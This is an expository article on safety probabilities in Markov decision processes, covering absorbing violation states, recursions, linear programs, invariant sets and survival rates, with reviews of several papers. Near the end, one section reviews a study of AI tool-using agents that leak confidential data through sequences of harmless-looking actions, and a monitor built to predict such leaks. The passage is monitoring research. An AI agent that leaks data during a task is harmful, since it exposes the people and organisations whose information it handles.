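For the other half, they divide the states into three groups: K(1), where the highest gain is 1; the states outside C, where it is 0; and the rest of C, where it lies in between. Under an optimal policy, the gain at the starting state equals the expected gain at the state the system occupies k steps later. If the probability of still being in the in-between states vanishes as k grows, only K(1) contributes in the limit, and the gain equals the probability of ending up there. On the roof, K(1) is square 3, so the robot's safety probability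 of 0.78 from square 1 is the probability that it reaches the wall before falling.

This argument requires the in-between states to be transient, meaning that, with probability one, the system visits each of them only finitely often. A state that is not transient is recurrent, meaning that a system starting there keeps coming back. The 2025 paper's lemma for this is true, but its printed proof is circular, because it assumes that an in-between state is recurrent and then derives a contradiction from the claim that the state is transient. The proof also wrongly takes recurrence to mean that the probability of being in the state tends to 1. For example, a system that picks one of two states by a fair coin toss at every step keeps returning to both, but is in each with probability one half.

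To see why the lemma holds, suppose that under some stationary policy the modified system starts in an admissible state x and keeps returning to x with probability one. It must have zero probability of reaching an inadmissible state, because it would get stuck there and never return. So the system stays in C forever with probability one, and x belongs to K(1). An admissible state outside K(1) therefore cannot be recurrent.

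The absorbing states are essential here too. With the ramp, a robot that always holds on square 1 keeps falling and coming back, so square 1 is recurrent even though it isn't in K(1). If the ramp is removed, the robot eventually falls and never returns to square 1.

The longer proof requires finitely many states. In an infinite model, a system could remain among the in-between states forever while visiting each one only finitely often. The short proof works without this restriction and applies to every policy, optimal or not. But the longer proof also shows that, in a finite model, a system that stays safe forever under an optimal policy ends up, with probability one, in states where it faces no further risk.

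### One sink and a single payment

Every inadmissible state in the modified model has reward 0 and no way out, so a designer can merge them all into a single absorbing state, or sink, without changing the answer. In 2025, Omidi and colleagues modelled an inverted pendulum on a grid of 201 × 201 = 40,401 states, of which only 121 × 121 = 14,641 satisfy the limits on angle and speed. With one sink, the model would have 14,642 states.

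Keeping the inadmissible states separate is useful because the long-run share of time in each one is the probability that the first violation happens there. In the 2026 follow-up, Omidi and colleagues use these shares to map where a simulated ship is likely to run into an island or a riverbank. A designer who only wants to distinguish a few types of accident could use one sink for each type.

Another variant counts a violation only once. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) gives the example of a chemical plant that may explode. A large negative reward for an explosion would make the controller avoid it, but the designer still wouldn't know how likely it is. The paper therefore measures risk separately. From an error state, the system moves to an added sink. This move counts as 1, and all other moves count as 0. The total for a run is then 1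 if it includes an error and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total is the probability of an error. The 1 is counted when the system leaves the error state, rather than when it enters, so that runs starting in an error state are included.

*J-P* (2024), a technical report on expected rewards in MDPs, uses the same device for reaching a target. The system earns 1 in a target state and then moves to a sink, where it earns nothing more.

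The payment has to match the way the designer adds it up. In a model where the system cannot return to C after a violation, the combinations give:

| Payment | Long-run average | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at every step in C | Safety probability | Infinite if the safety probability is above zero |
| 1 at every step outside C | Violation probability | Infinite if a violation is possible |
| 1 at the first violation only | 0 | Violation probability |

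The single payment gives simple equations, but they can have more than one solution. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the expected total costs from squares 1, 2 and 3 for the robot that always drives inward. Then w₁ = 0.2 + 0.8·w₂ and w₂ = 0.9·w₃ + 0.1·w₁. Because the robot never leaves square 3, the equation there is w₃ = w₃, which any number satisfies. Setting w₃ = 0 gives the correct violation probability from square 1, about 0.22, but setting w₃ = 0.5 also satisfies every equation and gives 0.61. The correct solution is the smallest nonnegative one, and *J-P* characterizes expected total rewards in general as least solutions of this kind.

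A designer can also assign a cost to only the first violation and still let the system return to safe states. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* adds one bit to the state, which starts at 1 and drops to 0 for good after the first unsafe step. The cost at each step equals this bit if the state is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The robot can then use the ramp and fall again, but only the first fall adds to the total cost. Once the bit is 0, no action can affect the total cost, so the paper's learning algorithm computes no policy for that case and restarts the simulation after each violation.

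## How are the safest policy and the safe set computed?

The safety probability from a state depends only on where the system can go next and on the safety probabilities there. For the robot on the roof, this gave two equations we could solve by hand. Larger models have two standard methods. One repeats a one-step calculation until the values settle, and the other gives all the conditions to a solver at once as a linear program.

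### Adding one step at a time

Let Vₙ(x) be the highest probability, over all policies, that a system starting at x commits no violation up to and including step n. With no steps to go, V₀(x) is 1 if x is in C and 0 otherwise. For each extra step,

Vₙ₊₁(x) = max over a of Σ Q(y | x, a) · Vₙ(y) if x is in C, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over all next states y. In each admissible state, the controller takes the action with the best expected value at the next state. The recursion can use the original probabilities Q, because it never looks at transitions out of inadmissible states. Fixing their value at 0 has the same effect as making them absorbing.

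Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, derive this recursion from the product of indicators, whose expected value is P(τ > n). If the system starts at x and the controller takes action a, the first indicator is already known, so it comes out of the expected value:

E[1(x₀) · 1(x₁) · … · 1(xₙ₊₁)] = 1(x) · Σ Q(y | x, a) · E[1(x₁) · … · 1(xₙ₊₁) | x₁ = y].

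By the Markov property, the expected value on the right is the same kind of expected product for a system that starts at y with n steps left. A better continuation from any y can only raise the sum, so the controller can use the best one from each y, which gives Vₙ(y). Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, point out that a single bit can store the running product.

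With a finite horizon, the best action can depend on the number of steps left. On square 1 of the roof, holding works with probability 0.9 and driving inward with probability 0.8, so holding is better with one step left. Holding is still slightly better with two steps left, at 0.81 against 0.80, but with three left, the probability of staying safe is 0.792 for driving inward and only 0.729 for holding. Abate and colleagues therefore look for Markov policies, which can change with time, and prove that taking the best action at each stage gives a maximally safe policy. A best action always exists if there are finitely many actions, but may not exist if there are infinitely many.

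### Four states and many solutions

Take a system with four states and no choice of actions. From x₁ it goes to a permanently safe state s or to x₂, with probability 1/2 each. From x₂ it goes back to x₁ or to a violation state u, again with probability 1/2 each. The safety probabilities satisfy v₁ = 1/2 + v₂/2 and v₂ = v₁/2, so v₁ = 2/3 and v₂ = 1/3. The recursion approaches these values quickly:

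| Passes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.6670 |
| Value at x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3340 |

If we start with 0 everywhere instead, the recursion keeps every value at 0. The system never leaves s, so the value at s never changes, and the values at x₁ and x₂ are averages of zeros.

Many sets of values are left unchanged by another pass of the recursion. For any number c, the values c at s, 2c/3 at x₁, c/3 at x₂ and 0 at u satisfy every equation. With c = 0.5, for example, x₁ gets 1/3, which looks as plausible as the correct 2/3. Setting every value to zero always solves the equations, so the solution is unique only if the safety probability is zero everywhere.

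The correct solution is the largest one with no value above 1. Let w be any such solution. Then w ≤ V₀ everywhere, since V₀ is 1 everywhere in C. A pass of the recursion takes averages and maxima, so it preserves this ordering. It leaves w unchanged and turns V₀ into V₁, so w ≤ V₁. Repeating the argument gives w ≤ Vₙ for every n, so w ≤ V, the limit of the Vₙ. In a finite model V is itself a solution, so it is the largest.

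Abate and colleagues also give a recursion for violation probabilities. It starts from 1 outside C and 0 inside, and takes the action with the lowest expected value. Its values are always 1 − Vₙ, so they rise instead of falling, and they approach the smallest nonnegative solution. In *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes*, Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014) study the unlimited horizon for much more general state spaces, including continuous ones. They too turn the probability of ever reaching a set into an expected total cost to use the existing theory.

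Vₙ falls toward the safety probability, so stopping early overstates safety. In a finite model, we can get a lower bound by starting with 1 on K(1), the set of states from which some policy is safe with probability one, and 0 elsewhere. These values rise toward the same limit because, under an optimal policy, a system that stays safe forever ends up in K(1). After four passes, the lower and upper bounds on the safety probability from x₁ are 0.625 and 0.6875.

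### From values to a policy

Once we have the limit V, finding a safest policy is easy. Call a stationary policy greedy if, in every admissible state, it takes an action with the highest expected V at the next state. Any greedy policy is safest. Under such a policy, V(x) equals the expected V one step later. Trajectories that have left C contribute nothing, so after n steps

V(x) = E[V(xₙ) · 1(τ > n)] ≤ P(τ > n),

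because V is never above 1. This holds for every n, so the greedy policy's safety probability is at least V(x). No policy can do better, since its P(τ = ∞) is at most Vₙ(x) for every n, and these values fall to V(x).

When the aim is to stay safe, the controller can take any of the actions that tie for the highest expected next value. This is not true when the aim is to reach a goal. Suppose a robot can wait safely or make a jump that reaches the goal with probability 0.9. The state's value is 0.9, and waiting also has an expected next value of 0.9, but a robot that always waits never reaches the goal. If the aim is only to stay safe, always waiting succeeds, so the state has value 1 and the jump is worse.

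The proof requires the correct V. If V is zero everywhere, every policy is greedy, including one that holds at the ledge until the robot falls.

A small error in the computed values can make a greedy policy unsafe. Suppose a machine can keep running, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation at each step, or shut down, which makes it safe forever with probability 0.95 and otherwise causes a violation. The correct value is 0.95, and the machine should shut down at once. After 50 passes the recursion gives 0.9512, which is only 0.0012 too high. But the computed value of running is still 0.9503, slightly above the 0.95 for shutting down, so a greedy policy based on these values keeps the machine running forever, and its probability of staying safe is zero. After one more pass, the greedy action is to shut down.

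A designer who stops the recursion after finitely many passes should therefore compute the resulting policy's safety probability separately. This computation doesn't involve choosing the best action, because the policy is fixed.

### The linear program

A linear program minimizes or maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns that satisfy linear inequalities. For a finite horizon, Schmid and Lygeros use one that requires the value of each admissible state at each step to be at least the expected next value under every action. They set the value at the last step to 1 and minimize the sum of all the values. This makes each value equal the expected next value under the best action, because the inequalities rule out anything lower.

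An infinite horizon has no last step at which to set the value to 1. If we drop the time index and keep the inequalities, the program sets every value to 0, just as the recursion does when it starts from 0.

Omidi and colleagues avoid this in their 2025 paper with a standard program for average rewards. It has two unknowns for each state, the gain g(x) and an auxiliary number h(x). The program minimizes a weighted sum of the gains, and any positive weights lead to the same g. For every state x and action a it requires

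- Carry-over: g(x) ≥ Σ Q′(y | x, a) · g(y)
- Reward: g(x) + h(x) ≥ r(x) + Σ Q′(y | x, a) · h(y)

where r(x) is 1 in C and 0 outside, and Q′ is the modified model.

In the four-state example, the system never leaves s once it gets there, so h(s) appears on both sides of the reward inequality and cancels, leaving g(s) ≥ 1. The same cancellation at u leaves g(u) ≥ 0. Under the carry-over inequality, these bounds make the lowest possible gains 2/3 at x₁ and 1/3 at x₂.

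The auxiliary h accounts for rewards that the system earns only temporarily. At x₂ the present reward is 1 but the gain is 1/3, and h makes up the difference. One valid choice for h is the bias, which in a safety model is the probability of a violation times the average step at which violations happen. From x₁ a violation has probability 1/3 and happens at step 8/3 on average, so the bias is 1/3 × 8/3 = 8/9.

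A short argument shows that g can't be too low. Take any policy, average the reward inequality over the first N steps, and take expected values. Almost all the h terms cancel, leaving

average of E[g(xₖ)] ≥ average expected reward + (E[h(x_N)] − h(x₀))/N.

The left side is at most g(x₀) by the carry-over inequality, and the last term goes to zero as N grows. So g(x₀) is at least the gain of every policy, and the minimization lowers it to the highest of these gains.

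A simpler version of the program uses one gain g for all starting states. It works if the system always ends up in the same recurrent class, a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. In the four-state example, s and u are separate recurrent classes. Since s requires g ≥ 1, the simpler program would give a gain of 1 everywhere, even at the violation state. Safety problems therefore need the "multichain" version, which allows several recurrent classes and a different gain for each state. This version is needed even when there is only one policy, as in the four-state example, because making violations absorbing creates a separate recurrent class for them. Omidi and colleagues give a different reason for using it, that the optimal policy may not be unique.

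To find the actions, Omidi and colleagues solve a companion program, the dual, which also has two unknowns for each state and action, z(x, a) and y(x, a). In a 2026 follow-up, Omidi and colleagues explain z as the long-run share of time the system spends in state x taking action a, and y as describing how the starting probability flows toward this long-run behavior. If the four-state system starts at x₁, z is 2/3 at s and 1/3 at u. We can take y to be the expected number of visits to the other two states, 4/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂. The policy chooses actions in proportion to z where z is positive, and in proportion to y elsewhere.

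### The double integrator and the pendulum

Omidi and colleagues tested the linear program in 2025 on two systems with continuous states, which they turned into finite models:

| | Double integrator | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 161 × 161 | 201 × 201 |
| Number of states | 25,921 | 40,401 |
| Admissible set C | position 0 to 4, speed up to 3 | angle up to 0.3 rad, speed up to 0.6 rad/s |
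| Number of actions | 81 | 81 |
| Sampled disturbances per state and action | 100 | 100 |

The transition probabilities for each state and action were estimated from 100 random disturbances. The next state under each disturbance was calculated and moved to the nearest grid point, and each grid point's probability was the share of draws that landed on it. The pendulum model has about 3.3 million state-action pairs, and each pair adds two inequalities to the linear program.

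In both systems, the program divided C into states with a safety probability of 1, states with a safety probability of 0, and a band in between. We can estimate where these regions lie for the double integrator. Full braking reduces the speed by 0.2 per step, plus or minus up to 0.1 from the disturbance. A point moving toward the upper limit at speed 2 therefore needs between 0.77 and 2.1 units of room to stop. It can always stop in time from positions up to 1.9 and never from positions above 3.23. Between those positions, the outcome depends on the disturbances.

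As α falls from 1 toward 0.4, the pendulum's α-safe set grows to nearly twice the size of K(1), while the double integrator's grows only slightly. The difference probably comes from how much force each controller has to spare. At 0.3 radians, gravity pulls the pendulum with a torque of 2.9 against the controller's maximum of 3, and disturbances can add another 0.75. The controller can overcome the worst disturbance only up to about 0.23 radians. Beyond this angle, the pendulum can recover only if the disturbances are not too unfavorable. By contrast, the double integrator's controller can always push twice as hard as the worst disturbance.

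Numerical precision probably also contributes to the double integrator's flat curve. At speed 2, a point just beyond position 1.9 fails only after about twenty nearly worst-case disturbances in a row. Even if normal noise were clamped at one standard deviation, so that 16 percent of disturbances took the worst value, twenty in a row would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. A solver can't distinguish such a state from a perfectly safe one, so the computed K(1) is larger than the true one. A search that checks only which transitions are possible would find K(1) exactly in the finite model.

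Omidi and colleagues compared their results with an earlier method based on a minimum discounted reward. Without discounting, that method gave the same safe set as theirs, but with discounting, its safe set changed with the discount rate. They also plotted the running times, though they don't state them in the text. As they added grid points, the linear program's running time grew much more slowly than the discounted method's. The discount rate had little effect on running time.

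They conclude that the linear program is significantly faster. But they solved the discounted problem by value iteration, which repeats a one-step calculation as the safety recursion does, so the two methods solve different problems with different algorithms. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether average rewards are easier to compute than discounted ones, or whether the linear program is faster than the safety recursion. Answering the second question would require running both on the same modified model to the same accuracy.

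### From the grid back to the real system

In their 2026 follow-up, Omidi and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the estimated finite models and do not automatically extend to the continuous systems. Rounding to a grid can remove real movement. In the double integrator, neighboring grid positions are 0.0375 apart. A point drifting toward the limit at speed 0.125 moves 0.0125 per step, which is less than half the spacing, so rounding puts it back where it was. At this constant speed, the point never reaches the limit in the finite model, although it does under the system's own equations.

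Sampling adds another error. An outcome with a probability of one in a hundred is missing from 100 independent draws 37 percent of the time. So if all 81 actions in a state carried this risk, about 30 of them would look risk-free, and the program would choose one of those. Over an infinite horizon, this error can change the safety probability from 0 to 1. That happens if the system has to stay in this state and face the risk at every step, because it will eventually fail but the estimated model contains no risk. The two test systems are less prone to this error because their worst disturbances are common. Their noise also has a known distribution, so one could calculate the transition probabilities directly instead of sampling.

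In *A two-step scheme for approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems*, Abate, Katoen and colleagues show how to control the rounding error over a finite horizon. They divide the safe set into cells, choose a representative point in each, and merge everything outside into a single absorbing state. The probability of moving from one cell to another is the exact probability that the original system moves from the first cell's representative point into the second cell. For systems without control that meet regularity conditions, they bound the error and prove that the computed safety probability converges to the true one as the cells shrink.

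A stricter threshold on the grid keeps states that are less safe than required out of the computed safe set. If the required probability is 0.9 and the error is at most 0.01, the set includes only cells that score at least 0.91. An infinite horizon is harder because a small error at every step can keep adding up.

Laurenti and Lahijanian describe finite models as one of two main approaches to safety guarantees for continuous random systems. The other uses barrier functions, which need no grid. In a simple version, a barrier function is a nonnegative function B that is at least 1 outside C and whose expected value never rises in a step from a state in C. The violation probability from x is then at most B(x). This bound may be loose, but it holds for the continuous system itself and for an infinite horizon.

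Neither the recursion nor the linear program checks what happens between time steps. At speed 3 with a time step of 0.1, a point moves 0.3 units per step, so it could cross a forbidden strip 0.2 units wide without any computed state lying inside the strip. Shorter time steps reduce this problem but make the rounding worse. On the same position grid with a time step of 0.01, rounding would keep every point slower than 1.875 in place.

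The designer therefore has to refine the grid along with the time step, and halving the spacing in both coordinates quadruples the number of states. Adding coordinates increases it much faster. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions take six coordinates, so a model with 161 grid points for each would have about 17 trillion states.

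## When is the probability of staying safe forever above zero?

The safety probability can be zero for every state and every policy, however fine the grid. Suppose the brakes on square 3 of the roof slip once in a thousand steps, sending the robot to square 2. A robot that starts at the wall and always drives inward now stays on the roof for about 46,000 steps on average, but it will eventually fall, so its safety probability drops from 1 to 0. Every other policy also has safety probability 0. With the original brakes, the robot could stay at the wall without any risk. In a finite model, a system can stay safe forever only if it has such a place.

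### A place to stay

An invariant subset is a set of admissible states that some policy can keep the system inside with probability one. In a finite model, the safety probability from a state x is above zero exactly when some policy has a positive probability of taking the system from x to an invariant subset before any violation. Once the system is there, switching to the policy that keeps it there makes it safe forever. Conversely, a system that stays safe forever under an optimal policy ends up in K(1), the largest invariant subset.

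The search for this subset starts with C and removes every state where each action has some chance of leaving the set. It repeats this with the remaining states until nothing changes. On the roof, the first pass removes square 1, because both actions there risk a fall. The second removes square 2, because both actions there can send the robot to square 1. Square 3 stays in the set if the brakes are good, but if they can slip, the third pass removes it and nothing is left. The search depends only on which transitions are possible, so a slip once in a million steps would give the same result.

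Many authors call such sets "absorbing", so they are easily confused with the absorbing states of the modified model. The designer made the states outside C absorbing by changing the model, and a system that reaches one earns nothing more. An absorbing set inside C is part of the real system, which earns 1 at every step while it stays there forever. The individual states in such a set need not be absorbing, as the system may keep moving among them. For systems with actions, Tkachev and colleagues distinguish strongly absorbing sets, which the system cannot leave whatever the controller does, from weakly absorbing sets, in which some policy can keep it. An invariant subset is weakly absorbing.

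### Continuous states

Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Regularization of Bellman equations for infinite-horizon probabilistic properties*, study systems with continuous states and no choice of actions. They assume that C is compact, which in ordinary space means closed and bounded, and that the next state has a probability density that changes smoothly with the present state. Under these assumptions, the following statements are equivalent:

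- C contains no absorbing subset.
- The safety probability is zero from every state.
- The Bellman equation, which sets the value of each admissible state equal to the expected value one step later, has only one bounded solution.

We have already seen that a unique solution must be zero. For the converse, suppose the equation has a nonzero bounded solution. Without a choice of actions the equation is linear, so we can rescale this solution, flipping its sign if necessary, until it is positive somewhere and nowhere above 1. The safety probability is the largest solution with no value above 1, so it is positive somewhere too.

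To connect absorbing subsets with the safety probability, Tkachev and Abate use the same shrinking procedure as above. Let C₀ = C, and let

Cₙ₊₁ = the states in C from which the next state is in Cₙ with probability one.

Cₙ then contains the states from which the system is certain to stay in C for n steps. If none of these sets is empty, then by compactness some states belong to all of them, and these states form the largest absorbing subset. If some Cₙ is empty, every starting state carries a risk of violation within n steps. By continuity, the probability of staying in C for n steps is then at most some β < 1 for every starting state. The probability of staying in C for kn steps is therefore at most βᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows.

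Without compactness, a system can stay safe forever even when it has no safe invariant subset. Suppose a walker on the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … moves up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3, and reaching 0 is a violation. Although 0 is reachable from every number, the walker can stay safe by drifting ever farther from it. From n, the probability of staying safe forever is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. Faure, Finkel and Ye (2026), in *Quantitative Reachability Properties Beyond Decisiveness*, study the chains where this cannot happen. A chain is "decisive" if, with probability one, it eventually reaches either the target, here a violation, or a state from which the target is unreachable. Every finite chain is decisive.

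Having infinitely many actions can cause a different problem. Tkachev and colleagues give an example in which the controller's first move can set a counter to any whole number. The counter then goes down by one at each step, and reaching 1 is a violation. For any finite horizon, a large enough first move guarantees safety, so the recursion gives a value of 1 at every stage. But the counter eventually reaches 1 whatever the first move, so the true probability of staying safe forever is zero. They rule this out by assuming that C and the set of actions are compact and that transitions vary continuously. They then extend the 2012 equivalence to controlled systems.

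### An equation with one solution

If C does contain an absorbing subset, the Bellman equation has many solutions. Tkachev and Abate recover uniqueness by fixing the value at 1 on the largest absorbing subset, C′. For the other admissible states,

V(x) = Q(C′ | x) + ∫ V(y) Q(dy | x), with the integral over C outside C′.

The first term is the probability of moving straight into C′, and the second covers moves to the rest of C. In the four-state example, this fixes the value at s, which was free before, and leaves only the correct answers of 2/3 and 1/3. It works in general because the rest of C contains no absorbing subset, so the difference between two solutions has to be zero. (The proof needs C′ to have a boundary of zero volume, which excludes some odd fractal sets.)

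Their case study has four locations, with a position c between 0 and 1 in each. Locations 1, 2 and 3 are admissible. The system draws a new position at random at every step and changes location as follows:

- From location 1 it never leaves.
- From location 2 it moves to location 1 with probability c²/2 and to location 4 with probability c/2. Otherwise it stays.
- From location 3 it moves to location 4 with probability 1 − c². Otherwise it stays.

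At position 0 in location 2 and position 1 in location 3, the system cannot leave C at the next step, so C₁ contains these two points as well as location 1. But the next random position will almost certainly be riskier, so C₂ contains only location 1, and the procedure stops. The safety probability is therefore 1 in location 1. It is 0 in location 3, because the only way out leads to a violation. In location 2, it depends on the position. At position 1, the system leaves immediately and is equally likely to go to location 1 or location 4, so the probability is 1/2. It is lower at other positions, where the system is more likely to go to location 4 than location 1.

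Uniqueness also helps with computation. Iterating the modified equation converges from any starting values, with a known error bound. The error of existing grid methods grows with the horizon, so *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) reduces the infinite-horizon problem to a finite one with an explicit error bound. Finding C′ is the hard part. When only inner and outer estimates of C′ are available, the error in V is at most a constant times the volume between them.

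Wu and colleagues use a similar decomposition when the distribution of the disturbances is unknown. They assume that the disturbances fill a known, bounded range and that the equations of motion are known and continuous. Under these assumptions, they prove that some state in a compact set C has a positive safety probability exactly when C contains a robust invariant set, which the system cannot leave under any disturbance in the range. An engineer can look for this set without knowing how likely each disturbance is, and needs sampled disturbances only to estimate the chance of reaching the set safely from elsewhere. However, if disturbances can be even slightly stronger than assumed, such a set may not exist.

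### Noise that can reach the boundary from everywhere

Suppose that from every admissible state, whatever the controller does, the system has a chance of at least p of leaving C at the next step. Then under every policy

P(τ > n) ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ,

which goes to zero for any positive p. Tkachev and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the risk only has to appear within some fixed number of steps. The risk must also have a positive lower bound. For the walker above, the risk within any fixed number of steps falls to zero as the walker moves away, so the argument doesn't apply.

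Normally distributed noise has no maximum size, so in many models it can push the system out of a bounded C from anywhere inside it. Omidi and colleagues' double integrator and pendulum have perfectly safe regions only because the disturbances are bounded. If unbounded normal noise were added to the speed, both systems would have zero probability of staying safe forever from every state, even if a large enough disturbance were extremely rare.

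The result is therefore sensitive to tiny risks. A machine that takes one step per second and fails with probability one in a trillion at each step runs for about 32,000 years on average before failing, but its probability of staying safe forever is still zero.

If the highest achievable probability of staying safe forever is zero in every state, all policies tie, and the linear program or the recursion may return any of them, including the most reckless. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *EigenSafe* to earlier work that learns infinite-horizon safety probabilities. They argue that these probabilities are typically zero in every state unless the system can be made safe with probability one, which makes states hard to compare.

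### Comparing policies that all fail eventually

Designers can instead compare the probability of surviving to a fixed horizon, the mean time to violation, or the rate at which survival declines. The table lists all three for two policies for the robot with slipping brakes, starting at the wall. Both policies drive inward on square 1, but only one holds on square 2.

| | Always drive inward | Hold on square 2 |
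|---|---|---|
| Safety probability | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of no fall in 10,000 steps | 0.80 | about 1 in 21,000 |
| Mean time to the first fall, in steps | 46,055 | 1,055 |
| Long-run survival rate per step | 0.99998 | 0.999 |

The mean time to violation can be calculated from the same modified model. If each admissible step has a reward of 1 and there is no reward after a violation, the total reward is the time to violation, τ, and the expected total reward is its mean. This mean is infinite wherever the safety probability is above zero. Tkachev and Abate prove that it is finite everywhere else if C is compact. In location 3 of their case study, the mean ranges from exactly one step at position 0 to just under three at position 1.

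For the long-run survival rate, fix a policy and write M for the matrix of transition probabilities between admissible states. Its rows add up to less than 1 wherever the next step could be a violation. Multiplying a column of ones by M gives the probability of surviving one step from each state, and multiplying n times gives the probability of surviving n steps. Repeated multiplication by the same matrix makes one pattern dominate, so that for large n

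P(τ > n) ≈ c · φ(x) · γⁿ.

The number γ is the dominant eigenvalue of M, the one with the largest absolute value. Each further step multiplies the survival probability by about γ, whatever the starting state. The matching eigenfunction, φ, gives the relative chance of surviving a long run from each starting state. If φ is twice as high at one state as at another, a system that starts at the first is twice as likely to survive.

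This formula assumes that the system can get from any admissible state to any other before a violation. The policy that holds on square 2 breaks this assumption because the robot never returns to the wall after a slip. Under that policy, the survival rate is 0.999 from the wall but 0.98 from squares 1 and 2. The rate also cannot rank policies on the original roof. With good brakes, a robot at the wall survives forever under every policy, so γ is always 1. Only the safety probability distinguishes a robot that drives to the wall from one that holds at the ledge.

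The three measures can give different rankings. Suppose one robot has an even chance of falling on its first step and a risk of one in 10,000 per step afterward, while another has a risk of one in 1,000 at every step. The first has the better long-run rate and a mean time to falling of about 5,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for the second. But the second is more likely to complete any mission shorter than about 770 steps. If the mission length is known, survival to that horizon is the natural measure.

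### Learning the survival rate

Jang and colleagues estimate γ from recorded transitions, without a model of the system. A neural network ψ assigns each state-action pair a safety score, which is zero after a violation. If the scores are right, the expected score at the next step is γ times the current score. Training adjusts γ and ψ together to reduce the squared error in this relation. A second term keeps the highest score near 1, because otherwise a score of zero everywhere would fit perfectly.

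Other eigenvalues also satisfy the relation. The paper's explanation for why training should find the dominant one is based on power iteration, a standard method that repeatedly multiplies by the matrix and rescales until the dominant pattern has outgrown the rest. For neural networks, the evidence that this works is experimental.

The paper then trains policies to earn as much reward as possible while keeping γ above a threshold γ₀ close to 1. Since γ describes the whole policy, the paper replaces this requirement with an equivalent one for each state and action: the expected next score must be at least γ₀ times the present score.

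Jang and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks, including a running robot that must keep its torso low and a walking robot that must not drop a ball. They compared their method with an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores safety and two recent safe ones, RESPO and EFPPO. They report a better balance of reward and safety than all three, although in their introduction they only call the results "comparable" to modern methods. Episodes had a maximum length, so the experiments measured survival to a finite horizon, not the long-run rate.

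They also used the scores to choose actions for a real robot arm that pours almonds from a bowl into a pan. Any spill or collision counted as a violation. The arm had learned from 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failed ones. At each step its policy proposed 50 actions, and a filter picked the one with the tenth-highest score. With this filter, the arm was safer and more successful than with the unfiltered policy, and it also did better than a policy trained only on the successes. Choosing the highest-scoring action worked less well, which they attribute to unreliable scores for actions unlike those in the data. In one failed run without the filter, the score dropped at a poor grasp, before any almonds spilled. Each setting had only 20 trials, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

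The method needs examples of failure and, according to the paper, can mistake unfamiliar states for safe ones. During training, it may also overestimate safety until the policy stabilizes.

### Are AI agents certain to violate safety?

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies an absorbing Markov chain to AI agents that use tools such as email and file access. An agent might read a confidential file, write a summary and send it outside the company. Each action can look harmless, but together they leak data. The agent's risk level (safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated) depends on the most sensitive data it has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The violated level is absorbing because a sent email can't be taken back.

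They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, and estimated the transition probabilities from 285 of those runs. The five-step risks for "mild" and "critical" below are the paper's figures. The other five-step risks and the mean times follow from the published matrix, whose entries are given to only two decimals.

| Present level | Violation at the next step | Violation within five steps | Mean steps to violation |
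|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | about 27% | 14 |
| Mild | 13% | 46.3% | 11 |
| Elevated | 7% | about 30% | 14 |
| Critical | 7% | 29.5% | 14 |

The chain reaches "violated" with probability one from every level, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero for all four levels, even though their five-step risks differ substantially. The dominant eigenvalue is 0.93, the probability of remaining at "critical" for another step, so in the long run about 7 percent of the surviving runs fail at each step.

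An eventual violation is certain only if every admissible level has a path to "violated", so that C contains no invariant subset. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute the certainty to monotonicity, since an agent cannot unsee data or undo its use of a tool. Monotonicity alone isn't enough, because an agent could climb to "elevated" and stay there forever without a violation.

The model also has no state for a finished task. The recorded runs lasted between 2 and 25 steps, with an average of 8.3, and about 48 percent of them ended without a violation. Adding a "finished" state would give C an invariant subset, and the safety probability would no longer be zero. Suppose an agent at the critical level had a 7 percent chance of a violation and a 12 percent chance of finishing at each step. It would commit a violation with probability 7/19, about 37 percent. According to the paper, a violation is certain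 only for agents that run indefinitely without supervision, and the risk over the expected length of a task is what matters in practice.

Pooling different kinds of task distorts the model further. Violations occurred in all 100 runs on research and communication tasks and in 80 of 100 on data handling, but in only 3 to 4 percent of runs on debugging and system administration. "Mild" looks worse than "critical" partly because agents reach it mostly in communication tasks. Under the pooled matrix, an agent that starts at "safe" is slightly more likely to commit a violation within ten steps than one that starts at "critical". A statistical test also rejected the Markov property, so the risk level doesn't capture all of the relevant past.

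The paper therefore fits a separate chain to each kind of task and builds a monitor that raises an alarm when the risk of a violation in the next few steps is too high. On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8 percent of the clean runs. Much of this accuracy may come from knowing the kind of task. Across all 357 runs, flagging every communication and data-handling task would have caught 97 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the clean runs.

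## Does a discounted reward give the same answer?

Most reinforcement learning uses discounted rewards rather than long-run averages, so a designer could keep the modified model, with its absorbing violations, and discount the rewards. The resulting score is never below the safety probability and approaches it as the discount factor γ approaches 1, but for a given γ it can be much higher than that probability.

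### Safety until a random stop

Suppose a run first leaves C at step τ. In the modified model it earns 1 at every step before τ and nothing afterward, so its discounted reward is

1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1) = (1 − γ^τ)/(1 − γ).

A run that never leaves C earns 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ puts the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and its expected value is the discounted safety score

S(γ) = 1 − E[γ^τ],

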